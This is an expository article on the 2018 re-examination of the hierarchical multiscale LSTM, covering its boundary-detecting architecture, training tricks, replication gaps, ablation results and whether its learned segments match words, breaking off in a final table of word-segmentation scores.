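# The 2018 re-examination of the hierarchical multiscale LSTM by Kádár, Côté, Chrupała and Alishahi

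## The hierarchical multiscale LSTM and what was claimed for it

The hierarchical multiscale LSTM (HM-LSTM) is a neural network that predicts text one character at a time and marks where it treats a stretch of characters as finished. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a common kind of network for sequences. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016) introduced the model in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*. They reported prediction scores at or near the best of the time, and an internal structure that a person could recognise as something like words and phrases.

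Two years later, Kádár, Côté and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, re-ran the model, removed or changed its parts one at a time, and asked whether its good predictions depended on good linguistic structure. The network contains units meant to find segments, but it might predict well for other reasons. If so, a linguist who uses the model for its segments can't take its prediction score as evidence that they are good.

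### Who asked, and why about this model

Ákos Kádár, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi worked at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and Marc-Alexandre Côté worked at Microsoft Research in Montréal. Kádár was a doctoral student at the time. In his thesis, *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations* (2019), he thanks Alishahi and Chrupała as supervisors and lists the HM-LSTM study among the publications from those years that the thesis leaves out. According to *Members*, a page from the ILLC, a research institute in Amsterdam, Alishahi mainly studies computational models of how people acquire language, and Chrupała mainly studies models that learn language from speech and vision. Both helped organise BlackboxNLP in 2018, a workshop on what goes on inside neural models of language. Côté works on reinforcement learning and language understanding, mostly with text-based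 games, according to Microsoft Research's *Marc-Alexandre Côté*.

Kádár and colleagues complained that researchers in the field add design features and optimisation tricks to leading systems to improve the final score, but few find out which feature improved it. This makes a system hard to apply to another task. They had in mind computational linguistics, including its cognitive branch, which builds models of how people learn and process language. A network that finds units in raw characters without anyone marking them has an obvious appeal there.

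It also spares researchers some of the work of finding out what the network has learned. An ordinary recurrent network (one that carries a state forward from step to step) stores what it has learned about words in long vectors of numbers, which researchers usually study by probing. They feed text to the trained network, collect its internal vectors, and train a second, smaller model to predict some linguistic property from them, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular. If the smaller model succeeds, the vectors presumably carry the property. This inference is not safe, because the smaller model may be learning the property itself. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which even an LSTM with random weights produced vectors good enough for tagging parts of speech quite accurately.

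Kádár and colleagues contrast this with what they call white-box architectures, networks designed so that some of the learned structure can be read directly. The HM-LSTM qualifies because its boundaries are zeros and ones. But a network can have a readable part and rely mainly on other parts. Alishahi and colleagues describe a case from the 2018 workshop in which Hao and colleagues attached an external stack (a memory suited to nested structure) to a neural network and found that the stack went largely unused when an LSTM controlled it. A 2017 study by Williams and others gave Kádár and colleagues another reason for doubt. In that study, two models built to learn the tree structure of sentences parsed at about chance level or worse.

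### Predicting one character at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next, given the symbols so far. If the symbols are words, the list can exceed 100,000 entries, as Graves (2013) notes in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the model cannot predict a number or web address that is not on the list. If the symbols are characters, the list is short. Text8, a 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia on which Chung and colleagues tested the HM-LSTM, has 27 symbols, the letters and the space. But a character model must connect symbols that are further apart, since a link across five words spans nearly thirty characters.

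The score is bits per character (bpc), the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next character:

$$\text{bpc} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here T is the number of predictions and p is the probability that the model gave to the character that actually came next. A character given a probability of one half scores one bit, and one given a probability of one eighth scores three. Guessing uniformly among 27 symbols scores about 4.75 bits per character. A score of 1.25 bpc is equivalent, on average, to choosing among about 2.4 equally likely characters, because 2 to the power 1.25 is about 2.4. Scores vary widely from character to character, with the last letter of a long word scoring close to zero bits and the first letter of a new word sometimes scoring several.

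Graves also gives a conversion to perplexity, the same measure of uncertainty counted per word. Words in the test portion of the Penn Treebank, a newspaper corpus on which the HM-LSTM was also tested, average about 5.6 characters. Perplexity on that text is therefore roughly 2 to the power 5.6 × bpc, which is 128 at 1.25 bpc. Even a difference of 0.02 bpc changes the perplexity by about 8 per cent.

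Training minimises the same quantity on the training text. This loss has no term for words or phrases, so a boundary after "the" lowers it only if the boundary makes the following characters easier to predict.

### Three layers that update at different times

An LSTM holds a cell state c, which is its memory, and a hidden state h, which it passes to the rest of the network. At each step it computes three gates with values between 0 and 1, and a vector of candidate content g. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass on. In an ordinary stack of LSTMs, every layer does this at every character. Chung and colleagues objected that each step dilutes the memory slightly, so that in practice an LSTM retains information for a few hundred steps at most, and that updating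 every layer at every character takes a lot of computation.

Their remedy was to leave the upper layers alone until a lower layer has a finished segment to hand over. The HM-LSTM they tested on text has three layers. The first and second each have a boundary detector, with outputs z1 and z2, and the third has none. At every character each layer carries out one of three operations. Which one depends on whether the layer below has marked a boundary at this step, and on whether the layer itself marked one at the previous step. For layer ℓ at time t, the cell state becomes

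$$
c_t^{\ell} =
\begin{cases}
f_t^{\ell}\odot c_{t-1}^{\ell} + i_t^{\ell}\odot g_t^{\ell} & \text{UPDATE, when } z_t^{\ell-1}=1,\; z_{t-1}^{\ell}=0\\
c_{t-1}^{\ell} & \text{COPY, when } z_t^{\ell-1}=0,\; z_{t-1}^{\ell}=0\\
i_t^{\ell}\odot g_t^{\ell} & \text{FLUSH, when } z_{t-1}^{\ell}=1
\end{cases}
$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. UPDATE is the ordinary LSTM step. COPY leaves the cell state and the hidden state exactly as they were. FLUSH drops the old cell state and starts a new one. After UPDATE or FLUSH the hidden state is o ⊙ tanh(c), as in any LSTM.

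Only the second layer uses all three operations. The first layer receives a new character at every step, so Chung and colleagues fix the boundary signal below it at 1, and this layer never copies. The third layer has no detector, so it never flushes.

The gates, the candidate and the detector all draw on one weighted sum:

$$U h_{t-1}^{\ell} + z_t^{\ell-1}\, W h_t^{\ell-1} + z_{t-1}^{\ell}\, V h_{t-1}^{\ell+1} + b$$

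U, W and V are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned constant vector. The first term uses the layer's own previous hidden state. The second uses input from the layer below and is included only when that layer has just marked a boundary; for the first layer, this input is the current character. The third is the top-down connection, which is active only when this layer marked a boundary one step earlier. It is meant to give a layer that has just closed one segment some longer-range context for the next.

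The table illustrates the timing with the string "the cat s". Its boundaries are assumptions, not the output of a trained model. The first detector fires at both spaces, and the second fires at the space after "cat", as if "the cat" were a phrase.

| Step | Character | z1 | First layer | Second layer | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | 0 |
| 2 | h | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | 0 |
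| 3 | e | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | 0 |
| 4 | (space) | 1 | UPDATE | UPDATE | 0 |
| 5 | c | 0 | FLUSH | COPY | 0 |
| 6 | a | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | 0 |
| 7 | t | 0 | UPDATE | COPY | 0 |
| 8 | (space) | 1 | UPDATE | UPDATE | 1 |
| 9 | s | 0 | FLUSH | FLUSH | 0 |

At step 4 the first layer marks a boundary, and the second layer immediately takes in the first layer's summary of "the". The first layer resets one step later, at "c", when it discards its old cell state and receives the second layer's state through the top-down connection. The third layer, which the table leaves out, changes only at step 8. At step 9 the second layer has to flush because it marked a boundary at step 8, but the first layer has no finished segment to pass up, so the second layer restarts from its own previous hidden state and the third layer's state.

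Chung and colleagues describe FLUSH as a hard reset that completely erases the layer's previous states, and they say this forces the layer above to absorb the summary, which would otherwise be lost. Kádár and colleagues noticed that the equations erase only the old cell state. The input gate and the candidate still depend on the previous hidden state, so information "leaks" past the boundary inside the same layer. In the example, something about "the" can reach "cat" without passing through the second layer. Chung and colleagues also conjectured that FLUSH keeps the detectors from firing at every character, since each firing sends fresh information upward but the layer loses what it has accumulated. The leak reduces that loss, and with it the pressure to put boundaries in sensible places, but experiments are needed to show by how much.

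The network predicts a character at every step, although its upper layers may not have changed for some time. The output layer therefore uses the hidden states of all three layers. It multiplies each state by a gate, a single number between 0 and 1 computed from all three states, then adds the results and converts the sum into a probability for each character. Because the first layer changes at every character and contributes directly to the prediction, a network of this shape could in principle predict fairly well even if its upper layers received poor segments.

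### Training a yes-or-no decision

Networks of this kind learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss and adjusts the weights accordingly. A detector that outputs 0 or 1 cannot learn this way, because a tiny change in its input almost never changes its output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared several ways round this problem. They suggested that in recurrent networks, hard decisions about events at different time scales would let the slower layers update only when needed. One of the methods they compared is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard decision when the network runs but replaces it with a smoother function when computing gradients. The estimate is biased, because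 it is the gradient of a function that the network does not compute. Chung and colleagues still preferred this method to REINFORCE, which is unbiased but gives estimates that vary a great deal from sample to sample.

The stand-in for the hard decision is the hard sigmoid, a straight ramp cut off at 0 and 1:

$$\max(0, \min(1, \alpha x + 0.5))$$

Here x is the detector's input, its share of the weighted sum above, and α is the slope. Chung and colleagues write the ramp as (ax + 1)/2, so α = a/2. Their starting value of a = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5, and the maximum of a = 5 that they used on the Penn Treebank corresponds to α = 2.5. At α = 0.25, the line is tangent to the smooth sigmoid at zero.

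When the network runs, the detector outputs 1 if the ramp is above 0.5. Since αx + 0.5 exceeds 0.5 exactly when x is above zero, the slope α does not affect the decision, and changing it in a trained network would not move any boundary. The slope does matter in a variant that Chung and colleagues also tried, where the ramp gives the probability of a boundary and the network draws at random.

The slope changes only the training signal. The gradient through the ramp is α when x is between −1/(2α) and 1/(2α), and zero outside that range. With α = 0.25, a weak signal reaches every detector whose input is between −2 and 2. With α = 2.5, the signal is ten times as strong but reaches only inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, where the decision was close. So if two networks trained with different slopes end up with different boundaries, the difference comes from how training proceeded.

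Chung and colleagues gradually increased the slope during training, a method they call slope annealing, so that the ramp came closer to the step it approximates. They warned that starting with a steep slope can make training difficult. They used annealing on the Penn Treebank and a handwriting task, but dropped it for the two larger text collections because a good schedule was hard to find.

The name "straight-through" refers to more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which sets the derivative to 1 everywhere, from versions better grounded in probability. It also shows that using a stand-in function that rises from 0 to 1 like a cumulative probability approximates the true gradient of a noisy network. The hard sigmoid is such a function. It corresponds to noise spread evenly over the width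 of its ramp, so a gentler slope means more noise. The choice of estimator can greatly affect accuracy. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), which deals with quite different hardware and tasks, test accuracy stayed below about 93 per cent with the crude version in the hidden layer but exceeded 98 per cent with another estimator there.

### What Chung, Ahn and Bengio claimed

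They claimed the best result then known on Text8 and results comparable to the best on the Penn Treebank and on a second Wikipedia collection, which keeps the markup and special characters that Text8 lacks. They also claimed, based on pictures of the boundaries in sample text, that the network had discovered hierarchical structure without any boundary labels, and they called this structure "very similar to the intrinsic structure observed in the data". Finally, they claimed that the network's workings had become more interpretable. A reader can use z1 at the current step and z2 at the previous step to work out which operation the second layer performed, and can count how often each layer changes. Over one sample of 270 characters, the three layers changed 270, 56 and 9 times, a total of 335 updates where an ordinary three-layer network would make 810. Much of this saving in computation is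 theoretical, because in the form of the equations that Kádár and colleagues give for processing many texts at once, the gates run at every step and the zeros and ones then mask out the unwanted results. The claim about interpretability is true by construction, in the sense that anyone can see the boundaries. Whether they fall at the ends of words, and whether the network predicts well because they do, depends on what training produces.

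## Re-running the model and changing its parts

Kádár and colleagues asked Chung and colleagues for the HM-LSTM code and received it, an advantage many replications lack. They cite an attempt by Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo to reproduce three articles on opinion mining without source code. It failed on all three, partly because the articles left out details of preprocessing, architecture and settings. The HM-LSTM script helped, but it covered only the Penn Treebank experiments and differed from the paper in several places.

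### Filling the gaps between paper and code

The code included a weight penalty and an initialization scheme that were missing from the paper. The penalty is a term in the loss that grows with the squares of the weights, which discourages large ones. The initialization scheme set most of the starting weights as orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of a signal as it passes through, and drew the boundary detectors' weights separately from a uniform distribution. Kádár and colleagues kept the code's settings for the penalty and the initialization on both datasets.

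Other components, including layer normalisation, were in the paper but not in the code. Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units at each step to a common mean and spread, which tends to stabilise training. It can be applied at several points in an LSTM cell, and Kádár and colleagues followed the equations in the paper that introduced it. After several attempts, they also normalised the input and output embedding layers, because training was otherwise unstable.

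The code also lacked the published learning-rate schedule and trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training text) without one. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the schedule divides it by 50 whenever the loss on held-out validation text stops improving. Kádár and colleagues checked the validation loss after every epoch, which they call an informed guess, and added a rule for stopping early. The guess could matter a good deal because each cut is so large. On the Penn Treebank the rate starts at 0.002 and falls to 0.00004 after the first cut and 0.0000008 after the second, so a network that has one unlucky epoch early on may learn very little afterwards.

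The code also lacked a procedure for computing the final score. Kádár and colleagues adopted one from earlier work by Mikolov and others, in which the network reads the test text in order, 100 characters at a time, and carries its state from one stretch to the next. Resetting the state would force the network to predict the start of every stretch without context, which would worsen the score. Such details can determine the outcome of a comparison between models. Kádár and colleagues mention a replication of nine discourse parsers in which Morey and others traced most of the recent gains to differences in evaluation.

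The remaining mismatch concerns the model itself. In the paper, COPY leaves both the cell state and the hidden state of a layer alone. In the code, the third layer copies only its cell state and computes a new hidden state from it at every character:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$$

The output gate o depends on the layer's previous hidden state, so the hidden state can keep changing while the memory stays fixed. The layer receives no new text during this time, but the changes could in principle indicate to the output layer how many characters have passed since the last real update. This makes the top layer less idle than the paper's equations imply. Kádár and colleagues used the code's partial COPY for most experiments and also ran the full COPY.

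Kádár and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer LSTM for comparison. They gave it the same settings as their HM-LSTM because the original HM-LSTM paper does not give the exact configuration of its baseline, only that it had layer normalisation and the HM-LSTM's output module. On the Penn Treebank, every layer had 512 units. On Text8, the HM-LSTM had 1,024 units per layer, and they used the first 90 million characters for training, the next 5 million for validation and the last 5 million for testing. They had no access to the original preprocessed files, so they prepared both datasets themselves from the description.

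### How close the scores came

The table gives bits per character, where lower is better. The published figures are those that Kádár and colleagues quote.

| Model | Penn Treebank | Text8 |
|---|---|---|
| HM-LSTM, published | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| LSTM, published | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| HM-LSTM, re-run with full COPY | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| HM-LSTM, re-run with partial COPY | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Three-layer LSTM, re-run | 1.32 | 1.37 |

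The run with full COPY follows the paper by Chung and colleagues most closely, and on the Penn Treebank it missed their published score of 1.25 by 0.04. The run with partial COPY missed it by 0.02. Chung and colleagues reached 1.24 with slope annealing, but 1.25 is the right comparison because they got it with a fixed slope, which the re-runs also used.

A shortfall of 0.02 to 0.04 is not alarming for a re-run that had to fill gaps in the original description, since the original result changed by about as much when the set-up was revised. An early version of the original paper gave 1.28 at a fixed slope, with 500 units per layer and batch normalisation, a related technique that rescales across a batch of texts. The final version gave 1.25 with 512 units and layer normalisation. In the re-run, the plain LSTM also came out 0.03 worse than published, and the HM-LSTM still beat it, by 0.03 or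 0.05 depending on the form of COPY. On this dataset the original comparison more or less held up, at least with the original output layer.

On Text8, however, the HM-LSTM missed its published score by 0.07 and finished only 0.01 ahead of the plain LSTM. Kádár and colleagues suggest several reasons. The script was tuned for the Penn Treebank, and Text8 may need a different weight penalty, different starting weights or layer normalisation on different layers. The timing of the learning-rate cuts was also a guess, and their copy of the data may differ from the original. All are plausible, but the team tested none of them because they stopped work on Text8 at this point. The weight penalty looks like a good candidate, since one suited to a small corpus may limit a network's performance on a much larger one. But the plain LSTM trained with the same settings, so a problem common to both networks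 would not explain why they nearly tied.

The LSTM score of 1.39 that Kádár and colleagues treat as the published Text8 baseline may belong to a different collection. In the final version of the paper by Chung and colleagues, it appears only under the Hutter Prize Wikipedia text, which keeps its markup. An early version also lists no LSTM of their own under Text8. They revised the paper several times, however, and an intermediate version may have listed the score under Text8, so this may not be a mistake. If the score belongs to the Hutter Prize text, the HM-LSTM never had a published lead of 0.10 over a matching LSTM on Text8, and Kádár and colleagues were wrong to think their re-run LSTM had improved on a published baseline. The two re-run networks tied in either case. In the original Text8 comparison, the published score closest to the HM-LSTM's is 1.36, from a batch-normalised LSTM by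 Cooijmans and others, and the re-run HM-LSTM scored the same.

Scores have improved since then. *Breaking Quadratic Barriers* (2025) reports 1.04 bits per character on the Hutter Prize text, compared with the HM-LSTM's final published score of 1.32.

### Changing one part at a time

Kádár and colleagues did not reproduce the Text8 result, so they ran their ablations only on the Penn Treebank. The reference run below is the HM-LSTM with the schedule, layer normalisation, partial COPY and a slope of 0.5.

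| Model | bpc | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| HM-LSTM without schedule or layer normalisation | 1.39 | 16,000 |
| HM-LSTM with schedule only | 1.32 | 12,000 |
| Reference run | 1.27 | 12,000 |
| Reference, slope 0.125 | 1.28 | 14,000 |
| Reference, slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 12,000 |
| Reference, slope 1.0 | 4.32 | 4,000 |
| Reference, no top-down connection | 1.28 | 12,000 |
| Reference, simpler output layer | 1.25 | 10,000 |
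| Simple recurrent updates in place of LSTM updates | 1.40 | 18,000 |
| Three-layer LSTM | 1.32 | 9,000 |
| Three-layer LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.26 | 12,000 |

Kádár et al. report one score for each variant, with no repeated runs or error bars. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same network will usually differ a little, and the table doesn't show by how much. A difference of 0.01 should count as no difference, while one of 0.05 or more is probably real, though a repeat would still be useful.

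By that standard, the clearest gains came from the training procedure. The schedule improved the score by 0.07, and layer normalisation then improved it by another 0.05. Their combined gain is more than twice the HM-LSTM's lead over the plain LSTM, and neither has anything to do with segments. Kádár and colleagues did not run the plain LSTM without them, so the HM-LSTM may need them more than the plain LSTM does.

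#### Slope

Halving the slope to 0.25 left the score unchanged, and halving it again worsened the score by 0.01 bits. With a slope of 1.0, the score was much worse, at 4.32 bits. This is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely characters, so the network had learned almost nothing about how one character follows another. Both of its detectors fired at every character, so the first two layers discarded their cell states at every step.

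Kádár and colleagues conclude that high slopes hurt performance. They picked a slope of 1.0 because Chung and colleagues mention slopes of up to 2.5, but the original procedure raises the slope gradually, which is called annealing. The slope reaches 1.0 only at epoch 25 and 2.5 at epoch 100. The failed run held the slope at 1.0 from the first step, which the original paper had warned against. The failure supports that warning but doesn't show whether annealing helps, because the replication did not try it. By the original figures, annealing makes a difference of only about 0.01.

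#### Simple recurrent updates

One argument for the HM-LSTM is that a hierarchy makes learning over long distances easier. Gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through many steps, and an upper layer that seldom changes reduces the number of steps. An LSTM cell also counters this problem, so it is hard to tell which of the two is helping. Kádár and colleagues therefore built a variant that keeps UPDATE, COPY and FLUSH but drops the gates and the cell state, so that each new hidden state is the tanh of a weighted sum. The score rose to 1.40, and they conclude that the LSTM updates are essential.

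The loss is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its implications for the hierarchy are less clear, because the trained network did not have a working one. Its first detector never fired and its second fired at every character. Under this variant's rules, all three layers therefore changed at every step, so the upper layers never got the long stretches without updates that were supposed to help. The variant also differs from the HM-LSTM in that its FLUSH ignores the layer's own previous hidden state. This closes the leak described earlier, but it also means that a second layer that flushes at every character keeps no memory of its own. A simple network whose upper layers rarely updated might do better or worse than 1.40.

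#### The top-down connection

Removing the top-down connection changed the score from 1.27 to 1.28. Kádár and colleagues had expected that the network might work without it, because a layer retains some information after a FLUSH.

The result fits that explanation, but Kádár and colleagues did not test it directly by running an HM-LSTM with the leak closed. With 512 units per layer, removing the connection eliminates two matrices of 512 by 2,048, or about 2.1 million weights, not counting those that feed the detectors. A plain three-layer LSTM does not have these weights either. The HM-LSTM without them still scored 0.04 better than the plain LSTM, so the HM-LSTM's larger size probably explains little of its lead.

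#### The output layer

The most consequential change looks like the most trivial. Instead of weighting the three hidden states by gates, as the original output layer does, the simpler version joins them into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix. Written out, the two differ only in the gates:

$$\text{original: } \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{3} g^{\ell} W_{\ell} h^{\ell}\Big) \qquad \text{simpler: } \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{3} W_{\ell} h^{\ell}\Big)$$

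Here g is a layer's gate, W a matrix of learned weights and h the layer's hidden state. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The gated version can compute everything the simpler one can. If the weights behind the gates are all zero, every gate equals 0.5, and doubling the matrices W offsets this halving. So any advantage of the simpler version must come from how the network trains, or from chance.

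The simpler output improved the HM-LSTM's score from 1.27 to 1.25, the best result in the study and equal to the published one. It improved the plain LSTM's score from 1.32 to 1.26, so the HM-LSTM's lead shrank from 0.05 to 0.01. By the conversion given earlier, the plain LSTM's perplexity per word was about 21 per cent higher than the HM-LSTM's with the gated output, and about 4 per cent higher with the simpler one.

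This also casts doubt on the original comparison. Chung and colleagues introduced the gates so that the network could adjust the importance of each layer at each step, which makes sense when some layers have not changed for a while. Every layer of a plain LSTM changes at every character, but their LSTM baseline used the same output module. Its score of 1.29 may therefore understate what an LSTM of that size could do, and part of the hierarchical model's advantage may have come from the baseline's poorly chosen output layer.

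A single pair of runs can't establish this. The gated LSTM trained for 9,000 iterations and the one with the simpler output for 12,000, and an early cut in the learning rate might account for part of the gated LSTM's poor score. Repeating these four runs a few times would take little compute and would be the most informative addition to the study. On the other hand, the plain LSTM reached 1.26 with settings borrowed from the HM-LSTM, and tuning it separately could only have helped. Kádár and colleagues did not try the simpler output on Text8, where the two networks were already within 0.01 of each other with the gates in place.

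## Whether the learned boundaries match words and phrases

Chung and colleagues relied mainly on pictures to support the claim that the learned boundaries resemble words and phrases. A network's score does not show where it puts its boundaries.

### The original pictures

Chung and colleagues ran trained networks over two passages of 270 characters, one from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank, and drew a white block wherever a detector fired. The first detector tended to fire at a space or just after one, which they called somewhat surprising because the network had no boundary labels to learn from. It also fired inside words. In the Penn Treebank passage it fired after "tele" in "telephone", and they suggest that the network places boundaries partly where the next character is hard to predict, as it is after "tele" because many endings can follow.

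The second layer is harder to interpret, as they admit. They thought its breaks fell at reasonable places in meaning or syntax, giving the examples "consumers may", "want to move their telephones a" and "little closer to the tv set". These are not very persuasive, because "consumers may" is not a phrase in most grammars and the break after "a" splits "a little closer".

In the Penn Treebank passage, Chung and colleagues counted 56 changes to the second layer and 9 to the third. The second detector therefore fired 9 times, or once per 30 characters. The second layer's 56 changes include flushes, up to 9 of which may have happened when the first detector did not fire. The first detector therefore fired between 47 and 56 times, on 17 to 21 per cent of characters. At about 5.6 characters per word, a detector that fired exactly once per word would fire on about 18 per cent.

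The boundaries are about as frequent as word ends, but that is little evidence that they fall at word ends. A detector that fired at random on 18 per cent of characters would produce segments of the same average length, and only about 18 per cent of its boundaries would fall at word ends. Chung and colleagues did not count how many of their boundaries do. Each of their passages has only about fifty words, and they do not say how they chose the passages.

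Chung and colleagues also changed their account as they revised the paper. In the final version, they report that the first detector fires inside words, which contradicts the first version. They also tested the network on handwriting, where it reads a series of pen positions and predicts the next one. The first version used the first detector to divide a sample into strokes, and the final version used the second. They changed the network during these revisions, so each version may describe its own network correctly. If so, which layer finds which unit depends on details of training, and a user would have to inspect each new network to find out.

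### How often the detectors fired in the re-runs

Kádár and colleagues drew the same kind of picture for two of their own networks, one with layer normalisation and one without, using black to mark a boundary. They could not reproduce the original pattern in either. They also published how often each detector fired in every Penn Treebank run. The table adds the average segment length in characters, calculated as 1 divided by the firing rate.

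| Model | bpc | z1 rate | First-layer segment | z2 rate | Second-layer segment | z-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule or layer normalisation | 1.39 | 0.23 | 4.3 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 1.53 |
| Schedule only | 1.32 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.56 |
| Full COPY | 1.29 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.64 |
| Reference run, slope 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 4.67 |
| Slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 1.48 |
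| Slope 0.125 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 4.3 | 1.78 |
| No top-down connection | 1.28 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 2.29 |
| Simpler output layer | 1.25 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 2.06 |
| Slope 1.0 (failed) | 4.32 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Simple recurrent updates | 1.40 | 0.00 | none | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Kádár and colleagues expected the first detector to fire more often than the second, because the first should find words or parts of words and the second should find larger chunks. This held in all eight HM-LSTM runs that trained properly. In the original Penn Treebank passage, the first detector fired five to six times as often as the second, and only the reference run came close to that ratio.

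In all eight runs, the first detector fired more often than once per word. The two runs closest to the word rate, which fired on 23 and 25 per cent of characters, had the worst scores. The run with the best score fired on 64 per cent of characters, giving segments that averaged 1.6 characters. Even if that detector marked every word end, that would account for only 18 of every 64 boundaries. Parts of words don't explain the rest either, since English prefixes, stems and suffixes are mostly longer than 1.6 characters.

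Such frequent firing is consistent with the leak in the FLUSH operation, which means a layer loses less when it fires. In the best run, the first layer dropped its cell state at about two-thirds of characters, with no visible harm to the score. The run without the top-down connection is harder to explain. Firing normally brings in fresh context from the layer above, so removing that connection should make firing less useful, yet the rate rose from 0.42 to 0.64. This may be chance, since each variant was run only once.

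The second layer's segments might correspond to words or phrases, although the first layer's did not. In the reference run, the second layer's segments averaged 11 characters, about two words. With a slope of 0.25, they averaged 4.8 characters, a little less than one word. These lengths are plausible for words or phrases, but Kádár and colleagues did not check whether the segment boundaries matched word boundaries.

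### The same score with different segments

The strongest evidence in the study comes from two runs that differ only in slope. Both networks scored 1.27 bits per character, but the z-ratio was 4.67 with a slope of 0.5 and 1.48 with a slope of 0.25. Over a passage of 270 characters, the second layer would close about 24 segments in one network and about 57 in the other. The two networks therefore divide the text quite differently but predict it equally well, at least to two decimal places.

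Each slope was run only once, so the difference in segments may come from the random starting weights rather than the slope. That would matter to someone choosing a slope. It would also make a good score an even poorer guide to the segments, because the starting weights alone could triple the z-ratio without changing the score.

The pair cannot show that one segmentation is better than the other. Both may be poor, or each may catch some real units and miss others. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Kádár and colleagues argue that the quality of the segments "does not correlate" with performance, but in the results and conclusion they write more cautiously of "segmentation behavior". The evidence supports only the cautious wording. They measured firing rates and printed examples, but had no measure of segment quality because they did not score any run against a gold segmentation, meaning word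 boundaries marked by people or by spelling.

They did not calculate a correlation for firing rates either, although their table has enough numbers for a rough one. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the order of the runs. Over the eight HM-LSTM runs that trained properly, the rank correlation calculated here from the published table is about −0.45 between bits per character and z-ratio, and about −0.71 between bits per character and the first detector's firing rate. Since lower bits per character are better, networks with a higher z-ratio or a higher firing rate tended to predict better.

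So "no relationship" is too strong a description of these eight runs. But the correlation of −0.71 falls just short of the usual 5 per cent significance threshold for eight cases, about 0.74, and layer normalisation confounds both correlations. The two runs without it had the worst scores, the lowest first-layer firing rates and two of the three lowest z-ratios. Layer normalisation probably changed the scores and the firing separately. Without those two runs, the correlations shrink to about −0.24 and −0.27, which are indistinguishable from zero with six runs.

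The direction of the larger correlation, −0.71, also fits poorly with the original claim. Every first-layer rate is above the word rate of 0.18, so a higher rate is further from that of words. If this correlation meant anything, it would mean that networks did better as their first-layer segments became less like words in length. The matched pair is better evidence than any of these correlations because only the slope differs between the two.

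### Finding a space or finding a word

Even if the re-runs had reproduced the pictures exactly, it would still be unclear how much the network had discovered, because the text contains printed spaces. The first detector can fire at every space just by having weights that respond strongly to that one symbol. In English text, spaces are explicit boundaries, although Chung and colleagues say the network had no explicit boundary information.

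The network's learning to close segments at spaces is still something of an achievement, because only the surrounding characters distinguish a space from the letter "e" in the data. But a linguist can get the same segments by splitting the text at its spaces. The method would be useful where spaces are missing, as in speech or Chinese writing. Chung and colleagues give languages without clean spacing as a reason to want such a network, although their language tests all used text with spaces.

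The handwriting example has the same weakness. At each step the network receives the pen's position and an indicator of whether the pen has left the paper. The true strokes in the picture come from that indicator, so the network's input already included the stroke boundaries.

*Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) raises a similar doubt about ordinary character-level networks, which have no boundary detectors. Earlier researchers had found a unit in such a network that seemed to track word boundaries, but they had trained the network on text with spaces, so the unit may mainly have been predicting the next space. The study therefore tested networks trained on text without spaces. These also developed a boundary unit, and in every language tested, most of the peaks in its activity fell at word boundaries. To measure this, the study fitted a single threshold to the unit's activity, so the classifier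 itself could learn little about words. Prediction alone can evidently lead a network to track words that are not marked in its input, but this does not show whether the HM-LSTM's detectors do so.

### Scores against real word boundaries

In *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models* (2019), Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom made the measurement that the 2018 study lacked, though for a different network and corpus. They trained a two-level HM-LSTM on the Brent corpus, transcripts of speech addressed to children aged 13 to 23 months. For this test, they used a version in which each character stands for one English phoneme (a distinct speech sound), and they removed all the spaces.

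They scored whole words. A model gets credit for a word only if it places both the left and the right boundary correctly and puts none in between. Their example is the sentence "do you see a boy", which a model divides as "doyou see a boy". The model has produced four words, and three of them are right, so its precision is 3/4, or 75 per cent. The sentence really has five words, so its recall is 3/5, or 60 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

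$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.667$$

With this measure, one missing boundary means two words are missed. An extra boundary inside a word means that word is missed and two wrong ones are added to the output, so the measure heavily penalizes a detector that predicts too many boundaries.

The table gives their results on the phoneme corpus, along with bits per character. They do not report bits per character on this corpus for the HM-LSTM.

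| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | bpc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM-LSTM | 8.1 | 13.3 | 10.1 | not given |
| LSTM with surprisal rule | 54.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 2.62 |
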